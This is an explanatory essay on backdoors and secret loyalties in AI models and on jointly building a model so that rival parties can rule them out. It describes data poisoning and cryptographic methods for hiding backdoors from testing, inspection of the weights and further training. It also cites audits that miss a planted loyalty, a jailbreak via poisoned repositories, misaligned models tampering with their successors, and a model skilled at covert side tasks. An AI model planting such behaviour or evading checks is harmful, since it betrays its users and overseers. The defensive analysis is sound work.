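# Inspecting AI Training Code, Data and Process to Rule Out Backdoors: Joint Construction and Its Limits

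## What is a backdoor in an AI model, and what would ruling one out mean?

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into the model and that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an input or circumstance known to the backdoor's maker. Until the trigger occurs, the model works normally, and people who test it may see nothing wrong.

Suppose a company sells a coding model to a thousand firms, and the model writes sound code for all but one. When it recognises that customer's files, perhaps from the way the customer's programmers name things, it leaves a small flaw in the code that checks passwords. The flaw looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and the customer doesn't know to look for it, but whoever planted the behaviour does.

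One proposed remedy is joint construction, in which parties who distrust one another agree on, inspect and supervise everything that goes into a new AI system. No developer has publicly built a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in this way. A rough idea of how a model is made helps explain what the parties would inspect and what they could conclude from a clean inspection.

### How a model is made

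A model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how strongly each unit in a large network of simple calculations affects the next. Training sets these numbers, and nobody writes them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the science, describes the stages of training.

The developer first collects text, much of it from the web, and removes duplicates and unwanted material. Then comes pre-training. A program feeds the model a passage, has it predict each next piece of text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form one such step is

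new weights = old weights − η × g(old weights, batch)

where the batch is the handful of passages in use at that step, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest, which the training code computes), and η is a step size that the developer chooses. Real training programs use more elaborate versions of this rule and apply it over and over for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

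Fine-tuning continues the same process on smaller, chosen sets of examples, such as conversations with the kind of replies the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code. The developer then deploys the final weights.

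It follows from the update rule that the final weights depend on a list of things one could, in principle, write down. These are the training inputs:

- the training code, which computes the gradients and applies them
- the data, in the order in which the code reads it
- the settings, such as the step size
- the starting weights, whether random or taken from an earlier model
- the random numbers, which a program derives from a starting number called a seed and uses, for instance, to shuffle the data
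- in reinforcement learning, the tasks and the graders

The chips matter a little as well, since different machines can round the same sum differently.

Outsiders seldom see any of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (data written by other AI models). It also mentions filtering and paid workers who choose between answers. This level of disclosure is normal, but an inspector who learns the kinds of sources used still has almost nothing to inspect.

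Much of the worry about backdoors comes from how AI models differ from ordinary software. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that conventional programs follow instructions someone wrote, so a malicious change alters text that a security tool can flag. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Once training ends, the effect is spread across the weights and cannot be traced to a line of code. Training data also gives attackers a good deal of influence to exploit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects what a system can do and what it tends to do.

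### From bias to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which covers a range of ways to make the model itself serve the attacker. They think sabotage is relatively easy to notice because developers measure performance all the time.

Systematic bias is at the mild end, for example a model that leans towards the Chinese Communist Party on every political question. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the least worrying form, since an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions. That seems right, but finding the bias may not explain it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether models play down their own makers' controversies, scored xAI's models at 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, where either end would require extremely biased answers all the time. A model can come to reflect its maker's views by design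 or by accident, and an evaluator cannot tell which from a score of this kind.

The next type is the basic backdoor, in which a trigger sets off a harmful response. *AI Integrity* opens with an invented case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of an American coding agent. The agent then adds exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software, and the bugs stay within the normal error rate. The developer finds out after nine months, by which time nobody can separate the safe code from the rest, and banks and agencies have to rewrite years of work. Basic backdoors are already feasible. In 2025 a researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety rules.

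A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to serve the interests of one party, which the literature calls the principal, across many situations, with or without a trigger. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes these loyalties along two dimensions: how wide a range of circumstances activates the loyalty, and how much freedom the model has in choosing how to act on it. A model that inserts one particular bug when given a password is narrow on both, while a model that looks for a chance to help its principal in every conversation, and chooses its own means, is broad on both. A secret loyalty counts as a backdoor only if it needs a trigger.

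Definitions of a secret loyalty differ slightly on who must be unaware of it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines it as a loyalty that operators, auditors and users do not know about. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a later essay, adds the developer to that list. The difference matters when the principal is the developer's own chief executive, because it is then unclear who "the developer" is.

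Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf, as a broad secret loyalty would require, but expected that this might soon change. It may already be changing. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. A model with a broad secret loyalty would need this ability, but the test called for secrecy, so the result is not evidence that Mythos 5.1 has a hidden principal.

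### Who might plant one

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled teams and a record of attacking industrial and weapons systems, though they risk retaliation if the victim traces the attack. An attacker can poison public web data without access to the company, but cannot control which of that data the developer will use. Poisoning the later stages of training mostly requires an insider, who may be a foreign recruit or an employee with a grievance. Banerjee and Aarne rate that threat as moderately likely. They think terrorist groups are moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed. They largely discount ordinary criminals, because ransomware or stealing the weights pays better.

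Banerjee and Aarne treat executives as insiders who deserve particular scrutiny, since a chief executive can often override security controls and influence the internal review. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) goes further and ranks the leaders of AI projects as the greatest source of risk, above foreign adversaries. The reasoning depends on automation. Training a frontier model takes many people, and Forethought accepted in 2025 that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent system without any of them noticing would be very difficult. If AI systems replace those people, a chief executive could order the systems to make the next model loyal, and that model could do the same to its successors, until a version reaches the military.

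A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could also do this on its own initiative. Companies already use their models to write code and want them to do AI research, so a misaligned model might have many opportunities to tamper with its successor's training.

The order of this list affects how far customers can rely on the developer's word. A developer with excellent security can protect its customers from a foreign state, so if that is the main danger, they might reasonably take its word. But if the main danger is the developer's own leaders, its word is worth very little, and any useful check must involve someone those leaders cannot overrule.

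### None found, none planted, well behaved

When people call a model free of backdoors they can mean quite different things.

People who say a backdoor has been ruled out may mean that somebody looked for one and found none. How reassuring this is depends on the search. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three fairly small models, of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to serve a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models were trained to encourage the user to act. With everyone else, they behaved like normal assistants. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models using five auditing techniques. None detected the loyalty when the questions drew only on the knowledge that a model can have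 a secret loyalty, or when they also drew on the activating condition. Detection rose above zero only when the questions drew on the politician's name, and then reached 17% at best.

So an honest auditor could have reported "no backdoor found" about a model that had one. The audit was modest, with only ten prompts per technique and no examination of the weights. Better searches exist, but cryptographers have shown that some backdoors can escape any feasible test of the finished model. Inspecting the training data may help. When Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of the data, it picked out poisoned conversations, though less precisely as their share fell. Even in the most diluted mix that share was about 3%, and a real attacker might need far less.

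A second possible meaning is that nobody planted a backdoor through the inputs that inspectors examined. This is a claim about the model's history, and it is the one joint construction is meant to establish. It covers only the inspected inputs, so a dataset that was added late and never read falls outside it. It also applies to a given set of weights only if those inputs produced them. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes its weights for the legitimate ones. The customer could then be running a backdoored model even if every inspected file was clean.

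In its most ambitious sense, ruling out a backdoor means predicting that the model will behave well. A clean history does not establish this, because training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody planted. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. If that is correct, an inspection of the training inputs would have found no sign that anyone planted the behaviour, and users would still have received skewed answers. Good behaviour so far does not prove a clean history either, since a backdoored model may behave perfectly for years if its trigger never appears.

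### Who would want to know that nothing was planted

A private buyer is in the same position as the customer with the flawed password check. It can review the code it receives, but a planted bug and an accidental one look alike, and the trigger may be something it would never think to test. It would like to know whether anyone had the chance to put the behaviour there.

Governments have begun to ask for steps in this direction. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), ordered the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, covering data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. The law applies to source code, weights, training methods and development data, which is close to the full list of training inputs above. It calls for contractors to follow good security practice but does not require them to let the buyer inspect a training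 run. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June, covers incidents such as poisoned training data, altered checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and the discovery of a backdoor. Both texts rely on the developer's own assurances, which are adequate when the threat is a foreign spy but much less so when it is one of the developer's executives.

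Treaty partners have the hardest problem, because each expects the other to cheat if it can. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies, the highest of which should hold up against deception. The Decoder, a news site, reports that this level is meant to be strong enough to support international agreements.

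For rival partners, a report that no backdoor was found is weak assurance, because the side that built the model may know more about hiding backdoors than the other side knows about finding them. If the claim is that the model will behave well, the partners may disagree about what good behaviour is. Two rival governments could still agree on which files went into a model even if they disagreed about almost every political answer it gave.

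Rival states might also need a model or some other tool to check on each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a state that helps develop a verification mechanism could hide a backdoor in it and use that backdoor to fake compliance.

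## What is joint construction, and how would it be carried out?

If neither of two rivals will accept a tool the other has made, they can try to build one together. People were discussing this idea, with AIs as the rivals, well before anyone trained a large language model.

### Two AIs build a third

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list called SL4 whose members discussed superintelligent AI, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. The companies can trade, in which case they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each keeps information from the other. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these costs but adds another, since the people who run a company don't always serve its owners. Dai thought AIs could merge without paying that last cost for ever after. They would create a third AI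 and hand it all their information and assets. If U₁ and U₂ are functions that score outcomes by the goals of the first and second AI, the new one would try to make

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

as large as possible, where w is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much the first AI's goals count.

Neither AI would have to trust the other's claim that the new one had this goal, because each could check during construction. Dai added that this seemed much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. An existing AI could show one program to an inspector and run another. That switch is harder to make if the inspector watches the machine being built from the start.

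Tim Freeman, who took part in the same debate, had proposed a way for one AI to prove to another what code it ran. Both AIs would watch the construction of a replacement that ran the stated code, and the original would then shut down and give the replacement everything it owned. In 2009 Dai pointed out that two AIs could merge by the same procedure if the second AI also shut down and handed over its resources. Dai called the technology "secure joint construction" because it had no established name. It appealed because the AIs could enforce an agreement without a court or any other third party.

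### What the critics asked

One critic asked for a formal example using two small programs that someone could write in Python that day. Dai replied with an imaginary construction service. In the example, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each player gives the service the text of a program, and the service builds one machine for each different text it receives. The players then choose whether to transfer their resources to a machine, which makes their moves from then on.

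In this game, the players are in a stable position if both submit the same program, which cooperates if everybody has transferred and defects otherwise. A player who does not transfer faces a machine that defects, and so earns at most 1 instead of 3. Others in the discussion worked out a general rule that the players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

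The example explains why the players would go along with the scheme, but it is little help in understanding backdoors, because the imaginary service always builds exactly what it receives. A critic in a related discussion showed why that assumption matters by imagining a contest between programs that read each other's code. The critic would submit a perfectly cooperative program after planting a small bug in the contest's own software. The bug would garble the program's input, so that it misclassified honest opponents as cheats and played to beat them. An inspector who read only the submitted program would find nothing wrong with it.

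Another objection was that one AI has to hand over its resources first, and the other could then keep its own. Dai's answer was to make going first safe by programming the new machine to act exactly as the first AI would have acted alone if the second fails to transfer its resources. Dai conceded more to the objection that the scheme leaves bargaining unsolved, since the two AIs still have to agree on a value of w, but replied that the aim was to remove the need for courts, not for bargaining. Dai also agreed that the whole discussion assumed the necessary technology.

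### The recipe and the product

Dai's AIs were programs, so they could look for the agreed goal in the source code of what they were building. A trained network has no passage of code that states its goal. Hatta (2026), writing about free software, explains that some software licences require the source code to accompany the finished program, so that people can always get back to a version they can read and modify. Generative AI breaks this link between program and source because, even when a developer publishes the training code, the result also depends on all the other training inputs, and on details as small as the low-level code inside the chips and how the work is spread over many machines.

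People who build a model together can therefore inspect its code, data and training process, and may be able to establish that nobody added anything harmful. But they can't then read the model's goals from the result, as Dai's AIs could. The difficulty of checking an existing AI has also changed. In 2008, Dai saw that an outsider could not be sure which code an AI was running. Today an outsider may have all of a model's weights and still not know what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Watching the construction helps with both problems, but it solves much less of the second.

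Dai's AIs also give up everything they own, so the new AI can carry out the agreement itself. But governments that build a model together would keep their money and armies afterwards, and either could ignore its output. They would build it to get a tool that they both trust.

### Inspect everything, then train it again

A version of the idea suited to trained networks came up in 2024 on a podcast from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked the researcher Carl Shulman how the United States and China could both come to trust the same AI adviser. Wiblin suggested that both sides could inspect all the data and reinforcement that went into the model for anything suspicious. Each could then train the model from scratch to confirm that these inputs produce the model's weights. Wiblin compared this to reading a program's source code and then compiling it (turning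 it into a form that a machine can run) to see whether the result matches. Neither speaker used the phrase "joint construction", which comes from the earlier debate about merging AIs.

Shulman thought this was too optimistic. People have planted vulnerabilities in open-source projects, where anybody can read the code, so exchanging source code isn't enough. Even a record of every change to the code and every meeting of the programmers might not be. Shulman had earlier pointed to Microsoft Windows. Russian or Chinese security agencies can search it for flaws and refuse to use it if they find one, but they can't reliably find them all.

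Shulman saw value in fuller records because they leave more places where a cheat might slip up. Someone who tampers with a single file has to make only that file look innocent. If inspectors also have the change log, the meeting minutes and the dates on which the data arrived, the cheat has to make all of these agree. This seems right, though fuller records help more against some attackers than others. A conspiracy that involves many people and files will find it hard to keep the records consistent, but one employee who adds a few sentences to a large dataset through the normal procedure may leave no inconsistency.

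In Wiblin's proposal, retraining can show that the weights came from the inputs, but it will reproduce any backdoor the inputs contain. Only the inspection can find that backdoor, and Shulman's doubts are mostly about the inspection.

### Before training

Astria and Belmark are two invented states that share a river. A treaty sets how much water each must let through its dams, and both want an AI adviser that reads the dams' reports and judges whether anyone has broken the treaty. Each could train its own adviser, which Shulman told 80,000 Hours would be fairly easy once AI is a mature technology. But neither would accept a ruling from the other's adviser, so they decide to build one together, a modest model with 7 billion weights. Astria mainly fears that the model will overlook shortfalls at Belmark's dams whenever a report contains some harmless-looking phrase, and Belmark fears the same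 about Astria's dams.

They begin by agreeing on a specification of the adviser's purpose and behavior, including how large a shortfall counts as a breach and what the adviser should conclude when a water gauge fails. They also have to specify who may give the adviser instructions, and who may alter it or turn it off. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, notes that an AI that lets a human shut it down could apparently not merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to somebody else. Astria and Belmark have a milder form of this problem, because if Belmark alone can turn the adviser off, it can do so the week before an unwelcome ruling.

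For AIs that might one day act as police or soldiers, Shulman wanted the factions to study the proposed motivations together and approve them by a large supermajority. With only two parties, this would give each a veto.

The two states should also agree in the specification, before training, which tests the finished model must pass and what happens if it fails. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data can produce models with slightly different biases. If either state can demand a new run without giving a reason, it can keep doing so until it gets a model biased toward its interests, without needing a backdoor.

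The states then list all the training inputs and commit to them. A commitment is a published cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file or number without revealing it. To make one, a program called a hash function, written H, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string under a good hash function. The states compute a fingerprint for each file, and then a single fingerprint for the whole list:

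hᵢ = H(file i), for each file from 1 to n

C = H(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

Moving even a comma in one of the documents changes C. Without this step, Belmark could show the inspectors one file and feed another to the training program. If a state wants to keep a file hidden for a while, it adds a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, so that the other state can't guess the contents and check the guess against the fingerprint.

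The list has to be complete, and routine items are the easiest to leave off, such as the script that removes duplicate documents or the program that cuts text into pieces for the model to read. The list also has to include the starting weights. If the states started from somebody else's model to save money, they would be building on training that neither of them had inspected, so they decide to start from random numbers.

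Each state then sends its own engineers to read the code, in line with Shulman's view that people whom each faction trusts should take part in creating, training or auditing such a model. The engineers look for things like a data loader that skips certain documents, or a grader that gives slightly higher scores to answers that favour one side. They also have to examine the software that compiles and runs the training code, since the critic's rigged contest shows the danger of reading the program but trusting everything around it.

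Belmark may want to keep some code secret, perhaps a fast routine that it developed for its own chips. Chaki, Schallhart and Veith designed a protocol for software suppliers who want the same thing. A dedicated server between supplier and customer lets the supplier convince the customer that its code has passed verification without revealing the code. This could work for a property that both states can write down exactly, such as that the routine multiplies numbers correctly. It would work much less well for showing that the code contains nothing hostile, because nobody knows how to state that property in a form that a server could check.

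Checking the data is a much bigger job. Suppose the adviser learns from 200 million documents. One person reading a document a minute, day and night, would need about 380 years, so software has to sort the documents, and people can read only a sample and whatever the software flags. The states do have one advantage over an outside auditor. As co-builder, Astria can insist on leaving out a document it objects to, whereas an auditor has to persuade the developer that something is wrong with it.

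Astria could abuse that right by striking out every history of the river that supports Belmark's claims. The adviser would then learn a one-sided account from documents that are all genuine. The states could limit this by letting each side strike out only whole sources, not single documents, and by requiring that each source removed be replaced with one of the same kind. After any change, the states compute C again.

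Once both states have accepted the inputs and fixed the data, they draw a joint seed, which determines the order in which the program shuffles the documents. The data must be fixed first because somebody who knew the seed in advance could arrange the documents to suit that order. The main difficulty in drawing the seed came up in the 2009 debate, when one participant suggested adding together a secret number from each player. Dai noticed that whoever picked second could steer the total, so each state commits to its number before either reveals one.

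### During training

Training takes place somewhere that neither state controls alone, such as a site in a third country with guards from both. Inspectors confirm that the program they start has the same fingerprint as the one they read, and they watch who enters and what anyone connects to the machines. Every thousand steps, say, the program saves a checkpoint, and both states log the checkpoint's fingerprint.

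Long training runs rarely go exactly to plan. Chips fail, or the error suddenly jumps and the engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip a few batches of data. These decisions change the final weights, so they are training inputs, even though nobody could have committed to them beforehand. The states can agree on rules for the common cases, such as resuming from the last checkpoint with the data in the same order after a chip failure. Both states must sign any other decision.

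This log is a good place to look for Shulman's slips. Suppose it records a fingerprint for the checkpoint at step 41,000, then shows the run restarting after a crash from a file that is supposed to be that checkpoint but has a different fingerprint. Either the file is damaged or somebody has replaced it, and the inspectors can stop the run until they know which.

If the adviser also goes through reinforcement learning, some of its training data won't exist until training is under way, because the model produces its own attempts at the tasks. The inspectors can check the tasks and graders in advance, but they can only record the attempts and their scores, and read them later if something looks odd.

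### After training

Either state can now replay part or all of the run from the recorded inputs and check whether the result matches the recorded weights. This is Wiblin's test of compiling and comparing. A match would rule out a secret substitution during the run, but rounding differences between chips can make an exact match hard to get.

Both states then sign the fingerprint of the final weights. If each weight takes up two bytes, the file is about 14 gigabytes, but a typical fingerprint is 64 characters and fits on one line of a treaty annex. The states also have to decide who keeps copies of the weights. A state with a private copy can test millions of phrasings on it, searching for some that happen to mislead the adviser. Even a perfectly supervised training run may leave plenty of these weaknesses, though nobody planted them. If both states have a copy, they at least have the same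 opportunity to find such phrasings.

The last step is to check that the copy in use is the one they built. Somebody could still substitute other weights, so the computer that serves the river commission should verify the file's fingerprint whenever it loads the file. But somebody has to trust that computer too. As Shulman pointed out to 80,000 Hours, the software that runs a neural network and connects it to its tools can contain ordinary software backdoors. If that software deletes one line from each of Astria's reports before the adviser reads them, the rulings will be wrong even if the weights are clean.

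It is also easier to show that the right program is running than to show that no other program is. A participant in a later online discussion of how AIs could prove their code to each other made this point about computer logs, and thought that a full answer would require knowing the other party's total computing power. Astria and Belmark have a simpler option for part of the problem. Each can run its own copy of the adviser on its own computer, with the same reports and settings, and they can compare the rulings. The rulings should agree apart from occasional differences caused by rounding, so a persistent disagreement means that something has gone wrong on one side. The comparison fails if the same tampered software has reached both computers, so each state should install the software from the files that its own engineers inspected.

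The states will eventually want to change the adviser, perhaps because they have amended the treaty or built a new dam. Further training produces new weights with a new fingerprint, and the old inspection doesn't cover that training. A few thousand new examples are far quicker to read than 200 million documents, but they need the same commitments, inspection and supervised run, because otherwise the first update would be the easiest time to plant a backdoor.

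## Why might testing and examining the finished model not be enough?

Joint construction would be slow and expensive, so Astria and Belmark might instead let one state train the adviser alone and give the other the weights to test for as long as it liked.

Testing works well for behaviour that turns up often. Suppose testers choose N inputs at random from the kind the model will meet, and a fraction p of such inputs activates a backdoor. Their chance of hitting it at least once is

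1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is close to N × p when that product is small. A million tests without a hit give about 95% confidence that p is below three in a million. That would reassure someone worried about accidental errors, since errors that rare usually do little harm. It is much less reassuring about a backdoor, because whoever planted it can supply the trigger whenever it is useful.

Suppose the trigger is a twelve-character password made from the 95 characters that an English keyboard can type. There are 95¹² such passwords, or about 5.4 × 10²³. A tester who tries a trillion of them has about one chance in 540 billion of finding the right one. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 17 million years. These figures assume that the tester already knows the trigger is a twelve-character password.

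Testers who have the weights can look inside the network for a hidden mechanism, or use gradients to search for inputs that change its answer. But cryptographers have proved that these methods also fail for some models.

### A signature check inside the model

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on old applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so it can sell this service to applicants.

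A simple version of the backdoor works like a combination lock. The firm divides the numbers that describe an application into n groups and picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each group. A small circuit added to the network checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, and compares the result with that group's secret bit. If all n groups match, the circuit replaces the normal verdict with one the firm has encoded in the application. For any given application, the chance that randomly chosen bits all match is 2⁻ⁿ. But the firm knows the bits, so it can make any application match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group.

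This version is a problem for the firm because anyone who reads the network can find the secret bits and use the backdoor too. So Goldwasser and colleagues replace the lock with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its holder uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones.

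The firm treats each application as having three parts: w, which is most of the content; y, a single bit that stands for the verdict the firm wants; and σ, a string of n bits of minor detail. If h is the honest model, the backdoored model h̃ gives

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

where +1 means approve and −1 means refuse. To activate the backdoor, the firm sets y, signs (w, y) with the secret key, and writes the signature in place of σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. If Belmark did this to a model that judged raw gauge readings, it would not need much room. One common kind of signature is 512 bits long, and a gauge that reports every hour produces 8,760 readings a year, so Belmark could hide a signature by adjusting the final digit of 512 of them.

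Finding an input on which h and h̃ disagree would amount to forging a signature, which no practical program can do. Testing with carefully chosen inputs therefore fails just as random testing does, even if the tester has the weights of both models. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, so it is about as safe as any in the field. The construction applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), because a neural network can compute any signature check.

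An inspector who examines the weights could notice a signature checker inside the network, even if they can't activate the backdoor, and that is reason enough for a buyer to reject the model. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and describe signature checks that fit into a few layers and look more like an ordinary trained network, but they don't prove that an inspector would miss them.

The bank could also train the model a little more to try to disrupt whatever the firm had hidden, but this may not work either. The same paper shows how to protect any network from further training by putting three copies of it side by side and returning the majority output. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority output stays the same. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight on its own, so it is zero everywhere and training doesn't change the weights. Three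 identical copies would be fairly conspicuous, however, so this method also works best when the customer doesn't inspect the network's internals.

### Changing only the random numbers

The paper's other construction stays hidden from people who do look inside. It concerns an older and simpler method called learning with random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer. The trainer draws m lists of random numbers g₁, …, gₘ from a bell curve, along with m random shifts b₁, …, bₘ, and leaves them fixed. Training sets only the output weights w₁, …, wₘ. The verdict on an input x is the sign, plus or minus, of

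w₁ cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(⟨gₘ, x⟩ + bₘ))

where ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

A cheating trainer picks a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ falls very close to a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, the cheat adds s to the input. The angle inside each cosine then moves by some number of full turns plus half a turn, and half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine:

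cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + s⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the verdict flips unless the sum was very close to zero. Most entries of s can be zero, so the cheat has to alter only a small part of the input.

To detect this backdoor, an inspector would have to notice that the lists g₁, …, gₘ are not quite random. As points in space, they form thin layers along the direction of s and look like ordinary draws from a bell curve in every other direction. Cryptographers call this pattern "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows s can see the layers at once, but detecting them without s is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid. If at least one of two such lattice problems is too hard for quantum computers, no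 practical program can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this holds even when the inspector has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer used. They also give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, common units that turn negative values into zero. That version relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which is roughly the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few columns of a large, noisy table.

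With this backdoor, unlike the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other, recover s, and use it on any other input. If a cheat sold the service to loan applicants, those applicants could soon sell it to others.

For joint construction, the result means that a trainer who supplies the random numbers can plant the backdoor while running the agreed code on the agreed data. Inspectors who read every line of code and every document would find nothing wrong. This is a strong reason for Astria and Belmark to draw their seed jointly.

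### How far the proofs reach

None of this proves that someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from an inspector who has its weights. In the random-features method, the hidden layer keeps the weights the trainer first gave it, whereas training a language model changes all of its many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive such training.

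*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any training method, but adds a step called obfuscation, which rewrites the finished model to conceal how it works. An inspector with the weights then can't tell an honest obfuscated model from a backdoored one. The paper also shows how to plant undetectable backdoors in language models, using ideas from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The proof relies on a very powerful form of obfuscation, and the paper leaves open whether weaker cryptography would be enough. Joint builders can simply refuse any obfuscated model, but an outside customer may not be able to.

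*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) moves closer to modern practice by covering a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which signals pass through several layers in one direction. The earlier proofs show that detection would take too much computing. Here, the backdoored and honest models follow almost the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power and all the weights could do little better than guess. The backdoor itself is more limited, though. For any input, its owner can find a very different input that produces an unusually similar output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find any such pair in a practical amount of time. A cheat might use this to make the model respond to a fraudulent document much as it would to an approved one.

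Undetectability based on lattice problems lasts only as long as those problems stay hard, and AI has recently made progress on some of them. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient. The random-features backdoor relies on general lattices, which need not have that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attack on systems built from unstructured lattices and that some of its other results strengthen those systems' foundations. So the new attack doesn't appear to affect the backdoor proof, and the evidence for the proof's assumption has, if anything, improved slightly.

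Even against structured lattices, the attack is far beyond any machine people could build. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper and a later paper on removing backdoors, called it "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). A future attack on general lattices could expose the random-features backdoor. The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe would stay hidden because its concealment is statistical, but such an attack might let other people use it.

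### Defending without searching the model

An inspector who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to stop it from working. One way is to check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model f from some class of models, and the distribution that inputs come from.
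2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/V. Here V is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender uses the suspect model's answers on random inputs to predict how a normal model would answer the new input, then repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

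This defence is easier when triggers are rare, even though rare triggers are hard to find by testing. The river adviser's weights take up 112 billion bits, so if it gave only yes-or-no verdicts, V could be no more than 112 billion. The frequency of a backdoor that affected one input in 10²³ would then be far below 1/V.

However, the general method takes exponentially long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of models that a program can learn efficiently from examples. They also give a very fast one for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. A tree normally needs an unusually long series of tests to treat one rare input differently, so the defender only has to count the tests for that input. But if one-way functions and the same powerful kind of obfuscation exist, no fast defence does noticeably better than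 random guessing for general circuits of moderate size, which can compute anything a practical program can.

The game is also easier for the defender than real life, because the attacker has to accept a random trigger. Real attackers choose their own, and if the game allowed that, they could defeat any defence in it. This weakens the results that favour the defender, but not the attacker's win on general circuits, which holds even with a random trigger.

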